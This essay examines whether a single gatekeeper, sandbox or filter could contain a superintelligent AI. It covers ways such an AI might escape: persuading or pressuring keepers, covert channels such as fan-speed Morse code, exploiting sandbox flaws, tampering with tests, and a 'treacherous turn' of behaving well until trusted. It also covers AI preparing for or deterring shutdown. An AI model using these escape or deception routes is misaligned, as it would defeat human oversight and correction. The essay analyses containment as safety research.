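# The "last firewall" idea: one person or one barrier against a superintelligent AI

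## What the "last firewall" idea is and why it appeals

*The Last Firewall* is a science-fiction novel that William Hertling published in August 2013. Its title is a convenient name for an older hope that a single person or technical barrier could stop an artificial intelligence far more capable than the people guarding it. In computing, a firewall is a filter on a network connection that lets some traffic through and blocks the rest. Hertling applied the word to a person, the novel's heroine. His announcement, *The Last Firewall is here* (2013), calls her "the last firewall standing between Adam", a powerful AI, "and his quest for world domination".

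The story takes place in 2035. According to a plot summary on the website Fourmilab, AIs have by then become a thousand times more intelligent than humans, and an Institute for Applied Ethics licenses them and uses incentives and a reputation system to control their behavior. Adam evades these controls. According to the review *After the singularity*, on Mal Warwick on Books, nineteen-year-old Catherine Matthews can oppose Adam because she manipulates the net through a neural implant that doctors put into her brain in infancy to stop seizures.

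Two details of the plot matter to anyone who borrows the image. Nobody planned to rely on Catherine alone; she is the defence that remains after the licences and the reputation system have failed and a team of investigators has vanished. She is also not an ordinary person. According to the Fourmilab review, the heroes may have to become more than human to win, so Hertling narrows the gap in ability between them and the AI before anyone has to stop it.

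AI safety researchers do not appear to use "last firewall" as a technical term, but similar terms exist. *The human firewall* (Beg, 2026), for example, discusses AI-driven influence and human vulnerability to it. The idea of a person as a firewall is common in workplace security. *Security Awareness News* (2022), a newsletter from the University of Texas at Arlington, says that email filters and firewalls block 99% of malicious messages and spam, and asks the reader to be the firewall for the rest. It adds that con artists know this and target the reader. Security professionals call this social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by deceiving or pressuring the people who run it.

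### Containment and the people who do it

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also uses. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence about stopping one comes from weaker systems, from people playing the role of the AI, or from argument.

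Containment, also called boxing or confinement, means limiting what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss containment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. They argue that because nobody knows in advance what abilities and motives a future AGI will have, a prudent team will test it thoroughly before using it. But if the system is at least as intelligent as a person, the test itself may be dangerous, because some goals would give the AI a reason to tamper with the test environment or copy itself. Containment is meant to prevent the AI from causing harm during the test.

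The last barrier is the final person or mechanism whose failure lets the harm happen. How much it has to withstand depends on the capability gap, which is how far the AI exceeds its keeper in the skills that decide the contest between them. Being better than the guards at chess, for example, wouldn't help an AI get past a locked door. The deciding skill is probably persuasion when a person holds the key, and it is finding flaws in code when the barrier is software.

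A person can serve as the last barrier in several ways, and what can go wrong depends on which. A gatekeeper talks with a contained AI and can release it. The closest everyday equivalent is a parole board member who interviews a prisoner and then votes. One player also takes the gatekeeper's role in the AI-box game, a role-play in which the other player, as the AI, tries to talk their way out.

A reviewer approves or refuses single actions or pieces of work. Amazon, for example, has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's signature on AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Many people now do a smaller version of this job without the title. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal by using tools such as code and web access. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)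 points out that agents ask their users for approval along the way, which makes those users overseers too. The role can matter. In a British government test in 2026, a human reviewer on an open-source project caught malicious code that an agent was trying to slip in (Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*).

An operator can stop a running AI system, much as a factory worker within reach of the red button can halt the line without approving each part.

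These roles roughly match terms in the oversight literature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human as "in the loop" when they approve each decision (the reviewer), "on the loop" when they monitor and step in on exceptions (the operator), and "over the loop" when they set objectives and look at aggregate results. A human over the loop sees individual harms late, so they could hardly be a last barrier against a harm that happens once.

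The technical counterpart is a single sandbox or network filter. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The program can write files and run commands, but only on a real or simulated machine with no path to anything valuable. A network filter lets the program connect to the network but checks each request against a list of permitted destinations. If either one is the only barrier between the AI and the outside world, it is a single point of failure, meaning that if it fails, the whole system fails.

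Most researchers on human oversight do not propose relying on one person or one barrier. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that either an individual or a team can do the overseeing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar, treats oversight as one safety layer in a larger risk management system, on the grounds that human oversight cannot address all risks. The last-barrier idea relies on that one layer to hold after everything else has failed, or where nothing else exists.

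### Why the idea appeals

Refusing looks easier than attacking. An AI trying to get out has to find an argument, a bribe or a software flaw that works. The gatekeeper only has to say no, and can decide to do that before the conversation starts, without needing to understand anything the AI says. On this view, being far more capable than the gatekeeper doesn't help the AI much.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives this intuition some support. It argues that a superintelligence need not be all-seeing, or become invulnerable as soon as it becomes superintelligent, so human defences may succeed against it. Its example is snakes, which have tiny brains and still bite 5 million people a year, killing 100,000. This shows that the less intelligent side can win an encounter. But a snake needs only one successful strike, so the bite statistics are not evidence that a less intelligent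 defender could hold every time, as a last barrier must. Moreover, the paper defends a different plan, which is to harden the many outside systems that an AI might misuse.

Another problem with the policy of always saying no is that only a gatekeeper can adopt it. A reviewer who refuses everything makes the AI useless, so a reviewer has to use judgement to tell good work from bad.

The idea also appeals because human judgement seems independent of the machine. If a person and a program make different kinds of mistake, the person should catch some of the program's. Companies talk this way too. Fay Kallel, a vice president at Intuit Mailchimp, told Axios in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that keeping people involved ensures that AI decisions align with human judgement, ethics and goals. The Straits Times column calls leaving the final decision to a human the "intuitive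 solution", one that people favour more readily as the stakes rise.

This arrangement is sound for a narrow tool. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws on policing, explains that the human doesn't have to check the tool's inner workings, only judge whether its output makes sense in a wider context that the human knows and the tool lacks. The paper argues that the arrangement fails with general-purpose AI, because such a system automates the analysis that the human would have used to check it. The human's judgment was independent because it drew on a separate source of information, which someone who sees only the AI's own summary of its work has mostly lost.

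A single barrier also takes few resources, and people can inspect it. A team with one sandbox can assign its best engineers to it, and an auditor can spend a month attacking it and record the results. At a security conference in March 2026, Emma Smith, Vodafone's global head of information security, said that her field relies on controls that are technical, automated and "that we can prove over time", according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). Her remarks support using a sandbox more than a human gatekeeper, because she said that security teams rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. She also did not think a human in the loop was a long-term solution at scale. Another speaker, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, said that people are too slow for many defensive tasks when the attacker is an AI agent. A human gatekeeper therefore takes little effort to use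 for one rare decision, such as whether to release a system, but far more for thousands of decisions.

"Prove over time" also depends on attackers staying roughly as good as they were. If they do, a record of holding off last year's attackers predicts next year's performance, but a superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than those attackers.

The idea probably appeals most because a barrier seems to work without anyone first giving the AI good goals. Alignment, the effort to build AI systems with the goals their makers intend, is an unsolved problem. If containment worked whatever an AI's goals were, a laboratory could be wrong about them and survive the mistake. In the popular version, people would notice a dangerous system and turn it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* treats this as the last in a series of checkpoints at which humans could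 supposedly still intervene. The paper finds it unconvincing, partly because a superintelligence might prepare for a shutdown attempt or make threats to deter one. That reply assumes the system has already gained some reach in the world. A defender can answer that containment exists to keep it from getting that far, but the argument then depends entirely on the barrier holding.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

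The best real example of one person standing between a machine and a catastrophe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel during the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. His centre had to validate any missile warning from a satellite system that the Soviet Union had brought into service only that year (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes to decide on a response, compared with the 15 that ground radars might give.

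The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles, so he correctly judged the alarm false. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, at a time of year when the sun, the satellite and the missile fields could line up.

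Petrov's case shows that a person can correct a machine's error using knowledge the machine lacks, in this case about how wars begin. It gives weaker support to the "refusing is easy" argument. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that he had all the data to suggest an attack was under way and that nobody would have criticized him for sending the report up, so passing the warning on was the easy course. Petrov also believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. If he was right, the barrier held partly because he happened to be on shift.

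It is not clear that Petrov was the last barrier. At least three further levels of assessment stood between the satellite command and a decision to launch, and some specialists hold that Soviet forces would have waited for actual nuclear explosions. Others think that a frightened leadership with minutes to spare might have retaliated. Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of the time unclear. The following year, the Soviet military apparently began using another satellite, in a different orbit, to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, adding an independent view rather than counting on another officer like Petrov.

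The larger limit on the story is that nobody was trying to deceive Petrov. Sunlight on clouds caused the false alarm, and he could recognize the error by reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real war. An adversary who knew how he reasoned and wanted him to believe in an attack would have shown him hundreds. The "last firewall" idea depends on whether a barrier can hold against an opponent that is more capable than its keeper and is looking for its weak spot, and Petrov's case leaves that question open.

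## Arguments from first principles, for and against containment

Several writers have tried to settle by argument whether a superintelligent AI can be contained. Each argument depends on its premises, which come from analogies, mathematics and what people know about computers and each other.

### Vinge's prisoner

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was answering the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler held that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought this "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. His argument has three premises:

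1. The prisoner thinks about a million times faster than the masters.
2. The masters let some information in, and they sometimes follow the prisoner's advice.
3. Given years to think, the prisoner can find "helpful advice" that the masters will follow and that happens to set the prisoner free.

The prisoner gets out because it thinks a million times faster than its guards. One hour for a guard is about 114 years for the prisoner. If the guard spends thirty seconds choosing a reply, the prisoner has most of a year to prepare for it.

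All that time lets the prisoner work out the consequences of what it already knows. It can rehearse every likely turn of the conversation, or search a program for flaws if it has the code. But it can't deduce facts that the evidence inside the house leaves open. If a random six-digit code opens the door, the first guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and a century of thought doesn't improve those odds. The prisoner can't deduce the guard's debts or family troubles either, and has to wait for the guard to reveal them. With one exchange every two minutes, the prisoner gets thirty chances to learn something new in its 114 years, almost four years apart.

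This gives the guard only limited help, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no observations can distinguish about a million kinds of guard (2 to the power of 20), and the prisoner has plenty of time to choose them. The prisoner in the thought experiment also starts with a great deal of information, because a reader who imagines being locked up already knows what people want and fear. An AI that had developed in isolation wouldn't know this. Today's language models are much closer to the reader's position, since developers train them on vast amounts of human writing.

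Vinge himself saw limits to this argument. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind. He also doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If the advice that would get the mind released depends on an insight it can't reach, extra centuries won't help. A mind that was smarter as well as faster might find that insight much sooner.

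The philosopher David Chalmers gives speed alone more weight. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his own work, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He considers it at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. But the Manhattan Project also took physical work. People measured how uranium behaves, built reactors and set off a test bomb, and a being in a sealed room would need somebody outside to do those things for it.

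The keeper also controls the computer the AI runs on. Chalmers has pointed out that people who run an AI inside a simulation can slow its clock, so the factor of a million in speed is partly the keeper's choice. Slowing the system makes it less useful, and this trade-off recurs in all the other arguments about containment.

### The leakproof box

Chalmers began with some hope for containment. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, he thought that simulated evolution was the most plausible route to AI beyond human level, and that running it inside a virtual world was the safest. The designers would allow "no red pills", meaning no action inside the simulation that lets anything out of it. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill does exactly that.)

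By 2010 he had concluded that a truly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A contained AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. At a minimum, they have to observe it.
2. Observing it carries information out of the box and into the observers' decisions.
3. The observers have the power to open the box.
4. An AI far above human level that knows enough about people can work out which outputs would lead them to open it.

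Chalmers infers that if a superintelligent AI seeks to leave, it almost certainly will. Even without holding a conversation, an AI that had read enough human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would get them to release it. Its keepers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. Chalmers doubts that they could do this completely, because the design of the AI's simulated world gives clues about who designed it.

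The first three premises are hard to deny. The fourth assumes that a winning output exists. A perfect player can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because no strategy wins against correct play. Similarly, there may be no winning output against a guard who has already decided to refuse. But people change their minds about things they were sure of, and an AI with many guards and many hours to work with needs to succeed only once. Even so, Chalmers's conclusion is much less certain without the assumption.

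The AI in Chalmers's fourth premise is "far above human level" in a strict sense, exceeding the smartest humans by as much as they exceed a mouse. For systems only somewhat above human level, he expected containment to work at first, long enough for people to study them, and he thought a virtual world almost certainly safer than a robot body. In his later reply, he added that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. A simulation that nobody observes might be quite safe, but people would have little reason to build one.

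### Oracles and human minds

An oracle is an AI allowed only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012. According to the abstract of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, oracles are "not particularly safe", because people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering or may become dependent on the answers. But they are still "strictly safer than general AIs", and their keepers can add further precautions.

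An oracle is "strictly safer" than an unrestricted AI in the sense that anything it could bring about by giving an answer, the unrestricted AI could bring about by giving the same answer, and the unrestricted AI has other means as well. This holds as long as people treat the two systems alike, which they might not. They may consult an oracle more often, and check it less, because they believe it is safe. They could come to depend on it this way even if it never tricks them. A finance ministry that has followed an oracle's advice for ten years, with good results, would find it hard to reject the advice in year eleven, and by then might have few economists left who could say what was wrong with it.

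An oracle might also have a reason to act outside its box. If its goal is to answer correctly, more computing power would help, and so would control over which questions people ask.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claims that the person in this arrangement is a weak point because human minds are not secure systems. Security engineers try to build a system so that no input can make it do what its owner forbids, and they hire people to attack it before they trust it. Nobody built the human mind to that standard. Flattery, fear and tiredness can weaken a person's judgement, and there may be other ways to influence people that no human persuader has found. An AI that understood people far better than they understand themselves could find some of these. Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate the danger with role-play games, but the argument doesn't depend on their results.

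A gatekeeper's own confidence is therefore poor evidence that they would resist persuasion. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) cites Schneier's Law, a rule from computer security that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. A gatekeeper who can't imagine an argument that would work on them is in the same position, because they have only tested themselves against the arguments they know.

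But something can be "not secure" and still usually work, as most front-door locks do. Yudkowsky's premise makes it likely that minds have exploitable weaknesses. It doesn't follow that an AI could exploit one in a particular guard, through a text window, and get released before a colleague notices. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, press this objection in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They hypothesise that persuasion is "not assured" and that an AI relying on it risks detection. A failed attempt could set the AI back badly, since it would show the keepers what kind of system they have.

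### The usefulness dilemma

Even if the gatekeeper never gives in, the people running the project still have to decide what to do with the AI's answers. If nobody uses them, the project has spent heavily on a machine that is no use to anyone. If people act on them, the AI is influencing the world through those people without leaving the box.

A contained system might propose a new molecule for treating Alzheimer's disease. Chemists can make the molecule and confirm its structure, but they can't predict everything it will do in a human body. The same is true of drugs that people design, which is why new drugs are tested on patients. But if 3,000 patients take the drug for two years and none of them suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the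 number of patients. If ten million people then took the drug, it could harm ten thousand of them.

Regulators tolerate that uncertainty partly because ordinary laboratories don't design molecules to defeat the trial. An adversary who knew that the trial lasted two years could choose a molecule that causes harm only in the fifth year, or only when taken with a common drug that the trial excluded. In either case, the trial data would look as good as a safe drug's.

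A defender of containment can reasonably reply that to plan this, the AI would have to predict human biology in detail, years ahead, and the necessary data may not exist. Like Vinge's prisoner, it would be short of facts. The molecule would also have to pass animal tests and treat the disease, or nobody would take it. These obstacles look like strong protection against an AI slightly better than today's chemists. Nobody knows whether they would stop a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more a better mind could extract from existing data.

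A drug designed by an oracle could also do harm even if the oracle isn't plotting anything. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them "the same way you do". Chemists who ask for a molecule that clears protein deposits from the brain may get one that does so but slowly ruins the kidneys. The oracle would have answered their question, and it would mention the kidneys only if its goals gave it a reason to. But containment was supposed to make it unnecessary to get those goals right.

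Bostrom has suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. If one calls the drug safe and another doesn't, the chemists know that at least one answer is wrong. If they all agree, how reassuring that is depends on how different the oracles are, since systems trained on the same data may share a blind spot or a reason to conceal something.

The dilemma is sharpest when the advice concerns containment itself. Vinge quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A drug's effects on patients give at least some independent evidence about it, but people who ask a contained AI how to improve its containment are relying on the one party with an interest in giving bad advice.

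### Narrower channels

If the danger comes from an AI's output, its keepers can restrict that output. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy developed this approach in the most detail, treating it as a problem in computer security. As Chalmers notes, it descends from the "confinement problem" that Butler Lampson described in 1973. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy proposed a protocol that he hoped might delay the harm from a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it.

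The protocol has to cover many routes. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, groups them under headings that include social engineering, attacks on system resources, attacks using undiscovered physics, escapes with an outside cause, and information leaking in. Some need no official output. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that could send Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. This is a covert channel, a path for information that the designers did not intend.

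For the official output, Babcock and colleagues credit him with two ideas: ranking kinds of communication by how much information they share, and restricting people to "safe questions". A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from the alphabet and the space, can carry up to about 14,000 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries one. One bit is too little for a speech, a bribe or a threat, so this limit removes most of Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive words. The guidelines reserve this kind of restriction for "heavy containment", which aims to stop the AI from sending any message complex enough for social engineering.

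Even a one-bit answer can do damage if the question is "Is this drug safe to sell?" A series of answers can do more, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from a million. The timing of an answer can also carry information. An oracle that can choose among a thousand distinguishable moments to answer can send about ten extra bits, so its keepers would have to release every answer on a fixed schedule.

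The choice of question therefore matters as much as the size of the answer. Suppose the chemists list fifty compounds that they invented themselves and would be willing to test, and ask the AI only which one to try first. Its answer carries less than six bits of information. A malicious AI could waste their time or steer them to the worst compound on the list, but it couldn't add one. This seems to be about the best trade-off available. The chemists search faster, but they give up every compound that no human would have thought of, which is most of what anyone would want a superintelligence for.

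The dilemma is therefore one of degree, because an AI that gives more help also has more influence. Competition pushes people to accept more of both. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that rivalry between humans would favour the more dangerous models. He was writing about rules built into the AI's mind, but his argument also applies to limits on its channels. A company that only lets its AI rank fifty compounds will probably lose to one that lets its AI design new ones.

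### Limits that bind any intelligence

In the 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater defend containment by disputing the assumption that an AI far beyond human intellect would be all but omnipotent. They hypothesize that reliable, though not perfect, safeguards against a superintelligence are "both sensible and feasible". They reason that some things are impossible or would take prohibitive resources for any mind, so greater intelligence would give an attacker little or no help against a safeguard built on one of those limits.

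They draw the limits from computational complexity (how much work a problem takes), information theory (what anyone can learn from a given signal) and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They then borrow the method of security engineering, in which engineers start from primitives (basic building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics) and combine them into protocols. Engineers also add working practices that keep the protocols usable, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

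In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept them. At first AIvan can find stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio signals, adopting ciphers meant to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

The one-time pad is the clearest case of a limit that intelligence can't overcome. Alice shifts each letter of her message along the alphabet by a random amount that only she and Bob know. If she shifts YES by 3, 10 and 7 places, it becomes BOZ, which AIvan sees. But shifts of 14, 0 and 6 would have turned NOT into BOZ, and every other three-letter word also has a set of shifts that produces BOZ. All 17,576 sets are equally likely, so AIvan can't learn anything from BOZ about which three-letter word Alice sent, even with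 a million years of thought.

The other limits are less firm. Quantum-resistant ciphers rely on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but haven't proved to be. A superintelligence that found a fast way to solve one of these problems would break the cipher without violating any law of computation. Even the one-time pad works only if its users keep the key secret, make it truly random and never reuse it. In the 1940s, Soviet producers duplicated some pad pages, and American codebreakers used the duplication to read part of the traffic.

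This example differs from containment in a more important way. Alice and Bob want to keep AIvan out of their conversation, whereas a gatekeeper talks with the AI, and a company that owns an oracle intends to read its answers. A cipher can't protect people from the content of messages they want to read, so nothing in the Alice and Bob story resolves the usefulness dilemma.

Eight years earlier, Babcock and colleagues gave another reason for caution. They looked up the main sandboxing and virtual machine products in a public database of software flaws. Every major product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more remained. An intruder who finds such a flaw doesn't need to overcome the limits of computation. They also considered an air gap, which means physically disconnecting the machine from the internet, and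 found that the AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware it runs on.

The RAND approach does seem useful for the release mechanism. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, and splitting secrets between them. One way to split a secret relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. The designers set the release code as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each of five people a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three of them can reconstruct the parabola and read off the code. With suitable arithmetic, two of them together learn nothing about the code.

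An AI that has charmed, bribed or frightened one keeper still needs two more, and each further attempt is another chance for someone to report it. This partly answers Yudkowsky. The scheme works best when the AI's influence over one keeper doesn't extend to the others. If all five keepers believe a false safety report produced by the AI, three of them will combine their shares in good faith. The scheme also does not rely on a single last person, so it is an argument for containment but against the "last firewall".

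### Containment as a way to gain time

The most modest case for containment is that the box protects people while they work on giving the AI good goals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats limits on what an AI can do as a temporary, auxiliary measure, because people will have to finish that work eventually unless they plan to keep the system locked up permanently.

Babcock and colleagues agree with Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it as a tool for developing AI with more robust safety properties. One is value learning, in which the AI learns what people value and promotes it. Another is corrigibility, which means that the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. A system with both properties wouldn't need containment, but experience with software suggests that nobody will get them right on the first try.

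Their guidelines divide the work into seven problems: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing the mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires and graceful degradation. A tripwire is a monitor that shuts the system down when it does something suspicious. Graceful degradation means that when one part of the defence fails, the rest still holds. To achieve this, they combine several dissimilar mechanisms, each of which may contain bugs.

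A tripwire that goes off will normally show a person what triggered it. If the trigger was text from the AI, the alarm has delivered the AI's message to a human, so the system may need to censor its own alarms. Usability also affects security, because if the container gets in the way of the research, somebody will eventually disable an important part of it to get their work done.

Gaining time is worthwhile only if people use it to learn something, and a clever AI can make that difficult. An AI that understands it is being tested has a reason to behave well until its operators trust it and then act differently, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Its good behaviour in containment is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave outside. Researchers might learn more by examining its internal workings or catching it trying to tamper with the tests. A delay also gives the AI time to think.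 If it runs at a million times human speed, a week gives it the equivalent of more than 19,000 years, so operators who want only themselves to benefit from the delay would have to slow the AI down or pause it.

In his later essay, Yampolskiy calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he goes further and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof of a similar limit.

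Chalmers reads Yampolskiy as saying that a contained AI should never be released, even with good reason to think it benign. Chalmers isn't sure this is right, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and he would prefer the first one to be benign. On either view, the box is not a permanent defence, because it protects people only from the AI inside it. If a less careful group is a year behind, even a perfect box gives its owners about one extra year.

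## Formal results: what can be proved or calculated

A mathematical proof would settle whether a superintelligence can be contained, which analogies about prisoners and guards can't do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) claims to prove that limits inherent in computing make containment impossible in principle. The proof is short and correct, but the result is narrower than the title suggests. Much of the remaining formal work is arithmetic about how often barriers fail.

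### The halting problem

The proof starts by asking whether an ordinary computer program, given a particular input, will eventually finish or run forever. The answer is often obvious, but not always. Suppose a program checks each even number from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will finish only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

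In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure, called Halts, existed. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs Halts on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. Contrary loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

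If the program finishes, anyone who runs it and waits long enough will see it finish. But waiting cannot show that it will run forever, because a program still running after a year may finish the next day.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result, R(D). They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that always returns an answer in finite time, TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it wouldn't. A second function, Control(R, D), then blocks the program or lets it run.

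They prove that Harm cannot exist by showing that it would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because the computation has no effect outside the computer.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I. If that finishes, HaltHarm runs a routine called HarmHumans, which harms people and takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
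4. Harm, applied to HaltHarm, would return TRUE exactly when T finishes on I. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem for every program.
5. Turing proved that nobody can do this, so Harm does not exist.

For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that the harming problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure finishes with the right answer for every program and input. They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including HaltHarm, and conclude as a corollary that the containment problem is "incomputable", so no single algorithm solves every case of it.

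### What the theorem does not rule out

The revised journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), starts by assuming that people already have a perfect box. It then examines whether experts testing the AI inside could verify that it is harmless before they let it out. On this reading, the theorem concerns the gatekeeper's decision about release and has no bearing on whether the box will hold. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, gave the public a broader message. It quotes one of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, as saying that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable".

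Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the original argument to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. But engineers only need to understand the program they are about to run, and they often can. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

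In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He accepts that people can completely verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses.

One of the examples in the original paper has since become evidence for CSER's side. Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, to show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs. For machines with five internal states, the record holder, discovered in 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 rival machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished the proof that none of them beats the record. An AI system is vastly larger than a five-state machine, so the example shows only that a problem with no general procedure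 for solving it can still be solved in a particular case.

Alfonseca and colleagues can reply by pointing to their assumption that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since useful work seldom requires it. But developers already build agents that write and run code, often without direct human supervision, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Developers could still adopt CSER's restriction, but it would remove a tool that makes agents useful. The same usefulness dilemma applies to formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works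 only for restricted programs, which are too limited for the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change.

A safety checker can also avoid the theorem by refusing whatever it cannot verify. The definition of "containable" requires the control strategy to allow every harmless program, but a cautious keeper can drop that requirement. Linux already has such a checker, the eBPF verifier, which admits small extensions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) lists it among several working mechanisms consistent with the impossibility results.

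A checker that never approves an unsafe program will always reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs one with the instruction "if this checker approves me, open the safe; otherwise do nothing". The checker must reject this program because approval would make it open the safe, but once rejected, the program does nothing and is therefore harmless. In a test on very small models, where an exact answer was available for comparison, a crude rule that banned any mention of the forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

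In this example, a person who trusts the checker can work out that the program is safe, but the checker can't certify it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that an AI system that verifies whether programs do something harmful cannot match human reasoning at that task if it is accurate and people trust it to be. A laboratory that uses one AI to check another therefore has to accept some gaps in what the checker can approve.

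A barrier may also work without predicting anything. Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser can carry out any computation, so by the theorem's standard, a prisoner with these tools could not be contained. Prisons nevertheless hold most of their inmates, because a locked door works the same way whatever the prisoner is planning. Alfonseca also drew a comparison with people in an article by Yuan (2021) for the technology site Synced, asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. He added that if human-level AI never arrives, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

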